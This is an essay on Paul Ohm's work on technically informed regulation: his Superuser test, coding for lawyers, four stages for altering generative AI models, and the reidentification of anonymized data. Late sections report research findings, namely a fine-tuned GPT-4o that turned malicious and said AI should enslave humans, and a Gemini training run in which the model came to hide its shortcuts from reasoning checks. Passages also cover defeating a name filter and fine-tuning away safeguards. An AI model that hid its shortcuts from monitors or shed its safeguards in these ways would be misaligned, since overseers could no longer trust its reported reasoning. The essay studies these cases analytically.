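# Paul Ohm on technically informed AI regulation and generative AI law

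## Ohm's career and how he tests claims about technology

Paul Ohm is a professor of law at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. He writes about privacy, computer crime, government surveillance and artificial intelligence. Throughout this work, he argues that rules for a technology often fail because the people who write them misunderstand how it works. A hacking law that Congress writes to catch master criminals can turn ordinary employees into felons. A privacy law can exempt data once the names are removed, even though the remaining details still identify the people. Ohm wants legislators and judges to learn how engineers build a system, and how people use it, before deciding what to require.

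Ohm came to law from computing. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists Yale degrees in computer science and electrical engineering in 1994, then two years as a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Georgetown Law, he also helped run and protect computer networks at RAND and Yale. He finished law school at UCLA in 1999, clerked for two federal judges, and worked as a trial attorney in the Justice Department's computer crime section from 2001 to 2005. In *Feeling Insecure?*, a 2011 University of Colorado magazine profile, he recalled helping to find a serial killer through the man's MapQuest searches. He also recalled finding a Pottery Barn receipt unrelated to the case in a suspect's inbox and starting to wonder why the government could see it.

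Ohm joined the University of Colorado's law faculty in spring 2006. Justia's profile *Paul Ohm* lists him there until July 2015, and by spring 2016 he was teaching at Georgetown.

During the Colorado years he took leave to advise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The University of Colorado Law School (2012) announced that he would start on August 27, 2012, in the Office of Policy Planning, which develops long-range policy and advises staff on cases that raise new legal questions. His subject was internet and mobile markets. An FTC (2012) staff chart updated that September lists him as senior policy advisor. He left in 2013. The public record gives his title and subject but does not connect him to any particular case, report or rule, so it does not show whether his advice changed a decision.

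### The Superuser test

*The Myth of the Superuser* (2008), a law review article about how Congress and the courts respond to hackers, shows most clearly how Ohm tests a technical claim. He defined Superusers as "users who can effect powerful change", whatever their motives, while answering readers of a 2007 post, also titled *The Myth of the Superuser*, in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier discussed a draft of the article. The word comes from Unix, an operating system on which the superuser account can do anything. According to the myth, nobody can find Superusers, no technical barrier stops them, and they know every loophole in the law. Ohm accepted that Superusers exist but objected that policymakers assume their power without asking for proof.

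In a series of posts on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy in April 2007, Ohm explained how the assumption gets into lawmaking. Police officials bring up botnets, networks of hijacked computers, when they want broader criminal laws. Privacy advocates bring up the hacker who could steal millions of identities with a few keystrokes. In the fight over copy protection, opponents say some hacker will always break the lock, and supporters say that is why they need a law against breaking it. Ohm accepted these stories as anecdotes but objected to using them in place of numbers. Richard Clarke, who oversaw cybersecurity in the White House, liked to say that "digital Pearl Harbors are happening every day", but Ohm could think of no sense of the phrase in which that was true.

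In *The Failure of Expertise* (2007), the last post on the subject, Ohm asked why experts fail to correct this sort of thing. He thought computer security experts rarely rated a risk as anything but "significant", whereas people who study nuclear plants or genetically modified food argue about probabilities. He blamed secrecy, since companies, hackers and police all hide their data, and how easily anyone can claim to be a computer expert. He added that vendors and police agencies gain from public fear, and that engineers leave questions of motive to criminologists, who leave computers to the engineers.

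He counted six resulting harms, and his second post focuses on two. The first is overbroad law. Congress drafts broadly because it fears an American version of Onel de Guzman, who confessed to writing the "I LOVE YOU" virus and went free because Philippine law did not cover what he had done. In 2007, Ohm read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, as so broad that it could make a felon of someone who breached a contract or sent a lot of email. Even if prosecutors declined the case, that breadth gave the FBI grounds to investigate and to read the person's messages.

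The second harm is excessive searching. Agents who want a warrant for a computer routinely swear that criminals "have been known" to encrypt files, rename them or hide them inside other files. Judges then typically let them open every file on the machine and keep it for months. But a man who emails a death threat may own none of these tools and have little reason to want them. The other four harms, which got about a line each, are suspicion of innocent experts, police time spent on suspects who take a lot of work to catch, security spending that nobody has justified, and scholarship that starts from bad premises.

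Ohm never listed his demands as steps, but in order they form a test that a legislative aide could apply to a bill. He discussed one such bill himself. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to drop the hacking statute's $5,000 damage threshold, at least where an attacker had compromised many computers, so that prosecutors could catch botnet operators.

1. Ask how often the harm happens and how much damage it does in total. Ohm saw very few statistics on how common botnets were, and the gap did not seem to bother Congress. Counting the experts is not enough, because a handful of them could cause a large share of the damage.
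2. Compare the expert with duller causes of the same harm. On lost personal records, Ohm cited Phil Howard and Kris Erickson of the University of Washington, who found organizational mismanagement in 60 percent of reported incidents and hackers in 31 percent.
3. Discount whatever nobody will document. A company may have good reasons to keep a break-in secret. If it then warns lawmakers about vague dangers, they should ignore the warning or give it much less weight.
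4. Predict whom prosecutors will actually charge. Ohm's guess was that the amendment would convict many people who had never run a botnet and would hardly ever reach those who had.
5. If the proof is missing, leave the law alone. Ohm called this an "anti-Precautionary Principle". The ordinary precautionary principle tells governments to act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete, and his presumption runs the other way for laws that target Superusers.

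Ohm proposed a milder version of this test for judges. Before signing a sweeping computer warrant, a judge should ask why this class of criminal is likely to have used these particular tricks. Ohm did not want the test to be demanding, and he thought police experience deserved some deference.

Ohm's own numbers would not pass every step of his test. The Howard and Erickson percentages count incidents, and one break-in can expose more records than a hundred stolen laptops, so they are a poor measure of total damage. Ohm conceded part of this, writing that opinion and qualitative evidence have too much in common with the anecdotes they are supposed to refute. He therefore put his hopes in better surveys and in the economics of information security.

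Schneier's deeper objection is that a skilled hacker can put what he knows into an easy-to-run program and give it to people with no skill. Schneier thought this made hacking fundamentally different from other potentially criminal skills. If one expert can equip everyone else, it hardly matters that experts are rare. One of Schneier's readers gave DVDs as an example. A single person worked out the encryption, and after a program called DeCSS spread, people with no training in cryptography could get past it.

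Ohm had anticipated this objection. His first post granted that Superusers can empower everyone else by building simple tools, and he addressed this "script kiddy" problem (the slang for people who run attacks they could not write) late in the article. Schneier had read that passage and still thought Ohm gave the point too little weight. In the public exchange, Ohm narrowed his claim more than he rebutted the objection. He said his main thesis was that policymakers skip the proof, and he held to it whether or not the Superuser turned out to be powerful. That seems right about the demand for evidence, because once a tool is in circulation its users are ordinary and numerous, and investigators can try to count them and the damage they do. But the objection does weaken the presumption against legislating, because a tool can spread faster than anyone compiles statistics about it.

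He still assigns the burden of proof the same way. In *The New "Normal"* (2026), Ohm reviewed work by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. He liked the phrase because it puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike anything before it, including those who expect it to end in human extinction. He allowed that they might be right but did not expect them to be. He disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about remedies. They rely heavily on making society resilient, while he would act now against the concentration of power and profit in a few companies. His remedy also involves acting before the worst harm arrives, which is in slight tension with step five, though Ohm could answer that the concentration already exists and can be measured.

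Daniel Barth-Jones used Ohm's test against him in *Re-identification Risks and Myths, Superusers and Super Stories* (2012), applying it to the feared "data intruder" in the debate over anonymized records. Ohm had done much to start that debate with *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010).

### Lawyers who program

Such a test requires numbers, and in *Computer Programming and the Law* (2009) Ohm argued that legal scholars should write software to build their own tools and data. He estimated in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that at least twenty tenure-track law professors in the United States had once been professional programmers, and that most of them rarely wrote code any more. The 2009 essay demonstrates his proposal with 350 lines of Perl, a programming language. Ohm wrote it in a format that lets a reader run the article as a program, but the feature broke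 when he had to paste the text into Microsoft Word for the law review's editors. He had already done the kind of work he proposed in 2006, when he and Tim Wu of Columbia University founded AltLaw, a free database of federal court opinions.

The bloggers at Computational Legal Studies (2009) welcomed the essay as an outline of their own programme, from retrieving legal data to analysing and visualising it. A short post at the Volokh blog, *That's a New One* (2009), was more sceptical and questioned what this added to empirical legal studies, the existing field that applies statistics to law. That objection is stronger when a program only gathers data for a statistical paper than when the program is useful in itself, as AltLaw was, or when computer science supplies the theory. James Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, takes up Ohm's proposal by using computer science as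 a source of theory. He thinks the theory of programming languages can help analyse how lawyers draft, because the right words in a contract change people's rights much as the right words in a program make a computer act.

Ohm took the idea into the classroom in spring 2016. He and Jonathan Frankle, who later wrote with him about delays that designers deliberately build into systems, created a three-credit Georgetown course called Computer Programming for Lawyers. The course had no prerequisites, according to the syllabus quoted on Patrick Durusau's blog (2016). Students learn Python, which beginners find fairly easy to read, and hand in a graded problem set every week. Ohm warns on his course site that he deliberately makes the problem sets tricky, with small details and odd cases that take hours to get right. An intermediate course followed in 2018. For one assignment, each student wrote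 a program to play rock, paper, scissors in a class competition.

The same skills carry over to legal work. Suppose a defence lawyer wants to know how often agents use the "have been known" language. A short script could search 2,000 warrant affidavits for the phrase and copy each case number, alleged crime and matching sentence into a spreadsheet. The lawyer could then show a judge whether agents say the same thing about email threats and network intrusions, which is the question Ohm wanted judges to ask.

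The first reason Ohm gives on the site for not hiring a programmer to do the work is price, since trained programmers often earn more than starting lawyers.

### When a model writes the code

AI has changed that calculation, because a lawyer can now describe the affidavit search in plain English and get a working script in seconds. The script comes from a generative AI model, a computer program that produces new text, images or code in response to a prompt, which can be a question, a set of instructions or a long document. A language model processes the prompt as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. The model contains weights, often billions of numbers, which developers adjust during training to improve its outputs. It uses these weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is. After "the judge signed the", it might give "warrant" a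 probability of 40 percent and "order" 25 percent. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The prompt affects the probabilities but doesn't change the weights. The model can write programs the same way because they are also text.

Ohm's course site does not discuss how this affects his case for lawyers who program. Georgetown's current biography still features his Python course, which it says has taught hundreds of students who started with no experience, and says he writes thousands of lines of Python a year. Others have debated whether lawyers need to code without referring to him. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice*, calls the claim that they must overstated and says law students do not need Python. The Law Gazette describes a course that asks beginners to explain how Python could automate a task but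 does not require them to write the program. A National Law Review piece argues nearly the opposite, that because AI handles the fussy syntax, more students can learn how code works, which they need to know if they are going to regulate it.

The argument that lawyers should learn to code to save money has clearly weakened, because they no longer have to choose between learning Python and paying a programmer. The argument that they need to understand the code has held up better. A lawyer who cannot read the script will not notice that it skipped every scanned affidavit or counted some of them twice, and a judge who relies on the total will be relying on a wrong number. First-year law students who built small tools with AI similarly learned that they had to verify the output, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vibe Coding Taught 1Ls as Much About AI Limits as AI Potential*. It is less clear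 whether people can learn to read code well without writing a good deal of it, though Ohm's weekly problem sets are based on the assumption that they cannot.

Ohm has also taken up AI law, which he first taught in fall 2023. His draft materials grew into *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook*, written with Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst. In May 2026, the three announced that Foundation Press would publish it. In his research on AI rules, Ohm looks inside the model at four stages where a developer can change its output.

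## Choosing where to change a generative AI model

Ohm had explained machine learning to lawyers in an earlier paper, *Playing with the Data* (Lehr and Ohm, 2017), which divided the work of building a model into eight steps: defining the problem, collecting data, cleaning them, reviewing summary statistics, setting some data aside for testing, choosing a type of model, training it and deploying it. Lehr and Ohm thought legal scholars wrote too much about the last step, when the model is running, and too little about the first seven. For example, a bank that wants to predict bad borrowers must first decide whether that means people who pay late or people who never pay, and its decision affects who gets a loan.

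In *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) single out the article as an exception in a field where scholars criticize black boxes without asking how people build them. They want judges to ask this too. They point out that in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a company's secret risk score at sentencing as long as it was not the deciding factor, but the court showed no interest in how the company had designed the score.

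The eight steps suit a model that does one job, but a generative model does many, and developers can keep training it after it works. In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, Ohm (2024) therefore proposed a new list of four stages at which someone can change what a model produces. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the supply chain more finely, into eight stages. One of these is alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Ohm instead treats alignment as a goal that developers mostly pursue during fine-tuning.

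### The four stages

| Stage | When | Cost in 2024 | Who can do it | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First, and rarely again | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | The richest technology companies and countries | Yes, in the weights |
| Fine-tuning | After pretraining, as often as needed | From a few dollars to millions | Anyone with access to a trained model, some data and a little skill | Yes, in the weights |
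| In-context learning | Whenever someone uses the model | The price of processing a prompt | Any user | No, it ends with the session |
| Filtering | Once the model is part of a product | Anything from trivial to very expensive | Whoever runs the product | For all users, until someone removes the filter |

Pretraining gives a model its general abilities, such as writing fluent English. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 570 gigabytes of text, using 3.14 × 10²³ computer operations, and the computing cost roughly $5 million by an outside estimate. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably hold a conversation. According to Ohm, the base version of GPT-4 would write racist abuse or instructions for making bioweapons.

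Fine-tuning further adjusts the base model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of what they want, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, a person or another model grades the outputs, and training shifts the weights towards outputs that earn better grades. The computing can cost very little. In early 2024 OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5, so one pass through a million tokens (10,000 sentences of 100 tokens each) cost $8. Good examples can cost far more, because a company may have to pay experts in bioweapons or election fraud to write and grade them.

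In-context learning requires no training. Researchers found that models solved more maths word problems when the prompt included "let's think step by step". The main limit on in-context learning in 2024 was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-4's standard window held 8,000 tokens, far too few for the U.S. Code. A company can also place a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, at the start of every user's conversation. Ohm thought this came close to building the instruction into the product.

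A filter is software outside the model. An input filter could catch a question about making a bioweapon before it reaches the model, and an output filter could catch the answer before it reaches the user. Since a model is a file that people can copy, anyone who obtains the file without the surrounding software gets an unfiltered model.

### Why Ohm prefers fine-tuning

Ohm advises using pretraining only for a model's most basic properties and fine-tuning for most other demands. His example of a basic property is an alleged pro-Western slant in Chinese companies' models, which might come from the large share of English text in their training data. Politeness is less basic, and a developer seeking it through pretraining would have to find the rude passages among billions of documents. Fine-tuning might need only a few thousand labelled examples, or a few hundred, because the model already represents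 language well. In one experiment he cites, researchers made a model's answers less objectionable with 80 handwritten questions and answers.

Google's C4 dataset shows how the search through billions of documents can go wrong. Google built it by taking a huge archive of web pages and deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Shutterstock, the stock photo company, had started the list to keep its search box from suggesting anything offensive. Because the list included phrases such as "gay sex", Google deleted a disproportionate number of pages on LGBTQ topics. It also kept offensive pages that used none of the listed words. A model trained on C4 could therefore have less information about sex and sexuality but be almost as offensive.

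A mistake of this kind is also slow to undo, since pretraining takes months. A developer who fine-tunes badly can test the result, discard it and try again. Ohm adds a legal reason, which is that statutes and injunctions usually arrive after a company has built something, and a general command to be "fair" gives an engineer choosing pretraining data very little to act on. He compares the process to a funnel, with pretraining at the wide end, where a judge's order would change everything the model does, and fine-tuning at the narrow end.

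The evidence in his case study on social bias is less one-sided than the advice. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky found that fine-tuning could correct bias inherited from pretraining with little loss of accuracy, though their models classified images and did not generate text. Other research that Ohm cites found that language models performed better on standard tests when developers dealt with bias during pretraining. He also reports the surprising idea that developers should leave biased text in, so that fine-tuning has a clear target to remove, but his footnote cites a paper on training models to follow instructions, which is weak support. He concludes that it is too early to say which stage is better and that a combination will probably work best.

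Better support came later from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen, Viégas and colleagues trained small language models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. Models trained on more abuse represented it more distinctly inside the network, and the researchers could then suppress it with less damage to the models' other abilities. They did this mainly by adjusting the network's internal signals while it ran, so the result is more direct support for leaving bad text in the training data than for fine-tuning to fix the model afterward.

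Ohm concedes that fine-tuning a model to stop defaming someone might make it worse at maths or slightly more racist, and that nobody can predict which. Users will look for ways around each fix, and developers will have to repair it each time. Some fixes will pass the company's tests but fail in public use, and others will never work. He also acknowledges that leaving pretraining alone could entrench the few firms that can afford to pretrain models.

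Fine-tuning also does not resolve a claim that the training itself was illegal. If copying a novel into the training data infringed copyright, teaching the model never to quote the novel does not undo the copying. The same problem arises under European data protection law when a company reuses personal data without permission. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that later fixes cannot cure infringement during training, and says that legal scholars rarely consider the question. It contrasts its view with that of Marino and colleagues, who see a possible route to compliance in machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

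US courts have not settled whether the copying is illegal. Two federal judges in California found fair use in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but the judge in the Meta case said that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful. Anthropic settled the remaining claims, over pirated books it had downloaded, for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ROSS had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool, which the court distinguished from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

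### An order to stop defaming someone

Ohm mentions defamation several times but doesn't work through the problem. Suppose a chatbot keeps falsely telling users that an accountant named Maria Keller went to prison for fraud, and a judge orders the company to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim.

Changing the pretraining data would do almost nothing to fix this problem. The false claim may not appear on any web page, because models often combine a real name with a crime someone else committed. Even if engineers found a page containing the claim, they would have to delete it and spend months training a replacement model. Deleting every page about Keller might make matters worse, because the model would then generate answers about Keller without any information to draw on.

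To fine-tune the model, the company could write 200 questions about Keller with accurate answers. If each question and answer took 100 tokens, a training pass would cost 16 cents at the 2024 price. Most of the work would be checking afterwards whether the model still makes the claim when someone asks in Spanish, asks for a short story about her, or asks which local accountants have criminal records. The company would also have to check that the model still answers accurately about accountants who did go to prison, and repeat the whole process when it replaces the base model.

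The company could state in the system prompt that Keller has no criminal record. This takes a minute to write and applies to everyone who uses the company's chatbot, but a persistent user might override it, and it wouldn't cover other businesses that build on the same model, because they would write their own system prompts. The company could also add an output filter that blocks any answer containing her name.

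OpenAI did something very similar. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped when it was about to produce certain names. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. According to TechSpot, OpenAI responded by filtering his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor.

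404 Media reported that the filter blocked the names even when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. But it also ended the chat if a listed name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt, so pasting in a news story that mentioned Turley would end the conversation. Nobody could tell which David Mayer the filter was meant for. IFLScience found that the misspelling "David Meyer" went through, and Willison noted that the block covered only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's service for software developers. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* described the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

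Ohm foresaw part of this. He wrote that a filter on a person's name could be "highly precise and effective", the only respect in which he ranked filtering above the other stages, and he warned in a footnote about nicknames and descriptions. But the filter matches only the name, so it blocks Hood's record as a whistleblower along with the false claim about him. It also blocks information about everyone else with his name.

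For Keller, I expect a narrower filter to be a better first remedy than fine-tuning, as long as the company runs the model itself. A second model could read each answer that mentions her and block only those that accuse her of a crime. The company could install this filter quickly without changing the model's other behaviour, and a judge could test it. Fine-tuning the model afterwards would reduce how often the filter has to block an answer. If the company has published the model's weights, fine-tuning becomes the better first remedy, because people who download the weights don't get the filter. Determined users might defeat either remedy, though by Ohm's argument about superusers, it matters how many would try.

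A German court has since handled a similar case without choosing a stage. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, got a high share of its money from federal funds. The order of the LG Hamburg, the city's regional court, quotes the post. On September 23 the court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading the false statement through Grok's account, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported that in a test after the order, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. Grok also output a claim that it had adjusted its responses to comply, but a model's output about itself is poor evidence of what engineers changed. xAI could have used a filter, a system prompt or more training.

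### Later evidence on training

Later evidence against Ohm's low opinion of cleaning pretraining data is strongest for dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of words to pick out documents for a second program to judge, whereas C4 deleted every page that contained a listed word. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pretraining, and they did no worse on unrelated tests.

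These models were small and could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but the result complicates Ohm's funnel. Biological weapons are a narrow subject, so the funnel would point to fine-tuning, which an attacker with the weights can reverse. A regulator has to ask both how broad the behaviour is and whether the fix must survive further training by someone else.

Fine-tuning can have stranger side effects than a drop in maths scores. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers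 changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The influence of the same code depended on what the request implied about the assistant's intentions. The experiment shows why a judge should want tests on subjects far from the one in the order, even though nobody would expect this result from fine-tuning a model on true statements about Maria Keller.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Ohm recommends applying a fix, observing the result and trying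 again, which works only if the observer measures what the model does.

Reinforcement learning has also made Ohm's claim that fine-tuning is cheap harder to defend. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending only about $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into the R1 reasoning model, after about $6 million on the base model. xAI's reinforcement learning and DeepSeek's R1 training both count as fine-tuning under Ohm's definition, as does his own $8 run, so the term is too broad for a legislator to use in estimating what a rule would cost.

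Context windows have also grown. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, accepts a million tokens, compared with 8,000 in Ohm's example. The whole U.S. Code still doesn't fit, but a company can now include a long, detailed policy at the start of every conversation. In-context learning has therefore become more useful to regulators than Ohm thought, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

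### Whether a rule should name a stage

Ohm guessed that his four stages would outlast the two years or so that a major statute takes to pass, and they have. European regulators now have to decide when someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on legal duties of their own. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so a company would need to fine-tune it on roughly 100 billion to exceed the threshold, compared with one million in Ohm's $8 example.

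A threshold of one third of the original training compute spares hobbyists and small firms, which is sensible. It would also spare anyone who repeated the insecure code experiment, since training on 6,000 examples takes far less compute than that. The amount of compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changed.

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, object to such measures in general. Their co-authors include Andrew Selbst, who is writing the casebook with Ohm. They argue that rules should normally target what people use AI for and what harm results, because technical thresholds go out of date and encourage evasion. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also changed the plants' genes but fell outside the rule. Similarly, if a law required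 companies to address defamation by fine-tuning, a company could comply even if its fine-tuning failed, and a competitor that used an effective filter instead would break the law.

I think they are right about defamation, and the Hamburg order shows that a court can demand a result and leave the method to the engineers. But the judge still needs Ohm's map to know whether a company is truthful when it says compliance requires retraining the model from scratch.

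Wang and Barocas allow technical rules when a rule about uses would be impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Among the cases here, biological weapons knowledge in a downloadable model is the best candidate for such a rule. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer filter other people's use of the model or stop them from fine-tuning away its safeguards, so a rule may have to cover the pretraining data.

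## Deciding whether data about people can be released

A hospital that publishes patient records cannot take them back, just as a company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. For decades the usual safeguard was to remove names before releasing data, and privacy laws in the United States and Europe encouraged this by exempting data that no longer identified anyone. In *Broken Promises of Privacy*, Ohm argued that these exemptions rest on the mistaken belief that removing names prevents people from being identified. He drew on research into reidentification, the practice of linking records stripped of names to outside information to learn whom they describe.

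### How matching restores a name

Ohm uses an invented hospital table of twelve patients as an example. Before sharing it, the hospital can suppress fields (delete them) or generalize them (make them less precise). The record of a patient named Forest changes as follows.

| Version | Name | Race | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forest | White | 10/23/1964 | Male | 02138 | Short of breath |
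| Four fields suppressed | – | White | – | – | – | Short of breath |
| Name suppressed, two fields generalized | – | White | 1964 | Male | 021* | Short of breath |

Suppressing four fields protects Forest, but a researcher can then do little except count complaints by race. The generalized version is more useful and still hides him fairly well. The table contains three white men born in 1964, so a neighbour who knows Forest's race, sex and birth year cannot tell whether he had shortness of breath, aching joints or a fever. But another patient, Hilary, is the only white woman in the table, so anyone who knows she visited the hospital can learn that she has hypertension. Yet according to Ohm, these changes would be enough for the table to count as deidentified under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law.

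Now suppose the hospital removes only the names. An adversary, as computer scientists call anyone trying to reidentify the records, has a second table that lists people's names, birth dates, sexes, ZIP codes and whether they smoke. A standard database command called an inner join pairs the rows in which birth date, sex and ZIP code all match. Forest's two rows match, so the adversary learns that he smokes and went to hospital short of breath. The adversary identifies six of the twelve patients this way. Beginners' textbooks teach the command, which is part of Ohm's answer to the objection that he had invented a superuser of his own.

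### AOL, Governor Weld and Netflix

Ohm built his case on three data releases. In August 2006 AOL posted 20 million search queries from 650,000 users. It replaced usernames with numbers, so that researchers could still follow one person's searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes in a particular subdivision, and several people with the last name Arnold. Two *New York Times* reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. The searches included "hand tremors" and "bipolar", but she said she often looked up medical conditions for friends. A stranger who identified her could easily have drawn false conclusions about her health.

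In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees without names or addresses. Governor William Weld assured the public that the records were safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people in the city shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could therefore pick out his hospital records, and she sent him his diagnoses and prescriptions.

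Daniel Barth-Jones, who used the superuser test to criticize Ohm, argues that the Weld case proves less than it seems to. The voter roll listed about 54,000 people in a city of nearly 100,000, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. (Ohm gave 54,000 as the number of residents, which obscures how many were missing from the roll.) Newspapers had also reported Weld's hospital stay, and an adversary would rarely have such information about an ordinary patient.

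Sweeney also used 1990 census data, without the voter roll, to calculate that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique for 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle could not reproduce that number and got 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. Ohm reported both estimates but put Golle's in the footnotes. Even by Golle's estimate, most Americans have a unique combination, but it identifies someone only if an adversary can find it next to their name.

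In October 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings by nearly half a million customers as part of a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan, who later helped develop the "normal technology" view of AI, and Vitaly Shmatikov found that an adversary who knew two of a customer's ratings, and their dates to within three days, could identify 68 percent of customers. If the adversary knew six ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, that rose to 99 percent. The researchers also compared the data with the public ratings of 50 IMDb users and identified two of them with near certainty. One of the two had rated films on Netflix that hinted at his or her politics and religion.

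### Useful or perfectly anonymous

Ohm concluded from this research that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." Any detail that helps a researcher tell patients apart can also help an adversary. But the claim rules out only perfect anonymity. Ohm borrowed an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork: if someone knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing average heights by nationality reveals her height. Ohm thought it would be foolish to ban height statistics for that reason, and he accepted that some anonymization techniques are very difficult to reverse.

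His main target was release-and-forget anonymization, in which the data holder alters the records, releases them and does not try to track what happens to them. He had stronger evidence against this practice from a study by Justin Brickell and Shmatikov, which compared common techniques with the extreme step of deleting everything except the field under study. They found that even modest gains in privacy destroyed almost all of the data's value for research.

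Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data, objected in August 2009 that Ohm's draft, dated six days earlier, had drawn broad conclusions from badly deidentified datasets. Ohm replied in the published version that AOL and Netflix were sophisticated companies, that thousands of less expert people anonymize data every day, and that better methods cannot protect records already released. El Emam and Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, defended deidentification again in 2011. Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, cite them among those who think established techniques keep the risk of reidentification minimal for most datasets.

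Ohm explains in his replies why bad releases are common, but he does not show that careful ones fail. None of his three cases involved data prepared to the HIPAA standard. After Sweeney's work, HHS, the federal health department, tightened that standard to require that birth dates be reduced to years and ZIP codes shortened. El Emam and Cavoukian therefore have the stronger argument about carefully prepared medical tables. As Hilary's row shows, careful preparation includes checking the actual records as well as deleting the fields on a list.

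### Why Ohm would regulate before anyone is harmed

Ohm worried most about matches accumulating, because each one gives an adversary more outside information for the next. Someone who links a Netflix record to an IMDb username might find the same username on a support forum for victims of child abuse. Ohm assumed that for almost everyone in the developed world, some database contains a fact that an enemy could use for blackmail, discrimination or theft. He called the scattered collection of these facts the "database of ruin".

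Ohm used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to describe how close an adversary has come to identifying someone. If *N* people are equally likely to be the target, the entropy is log₂ *N* bits, and each bit corresponds to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. For 54,000 Cambridge voters, this is 15.7 bits. Weld's birth date left six candidates and so removed 13.1 bits, his sex removed another 1 bit, and his ZIP code removed the last 1.6. Because a harmless fact can remove most of the entropy, Ohm wanted to regulate companies that hold huge collections of these facts, such as data brokers and search engines.

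He considered three less disruptive remedies and found them all inadequate. Punishing people only after they cause harm comes too late, because nobody can unlink two datasets once others have copied them. A ban on reidentification would be almost impossible to enforce. If Amazon gave a marketing firm its customer records without names, the firm could reidentify the customers without Amazon ever knowing. Ohm conceded that a narrower ban, covering only the trusted recipients of a specific database, might work.

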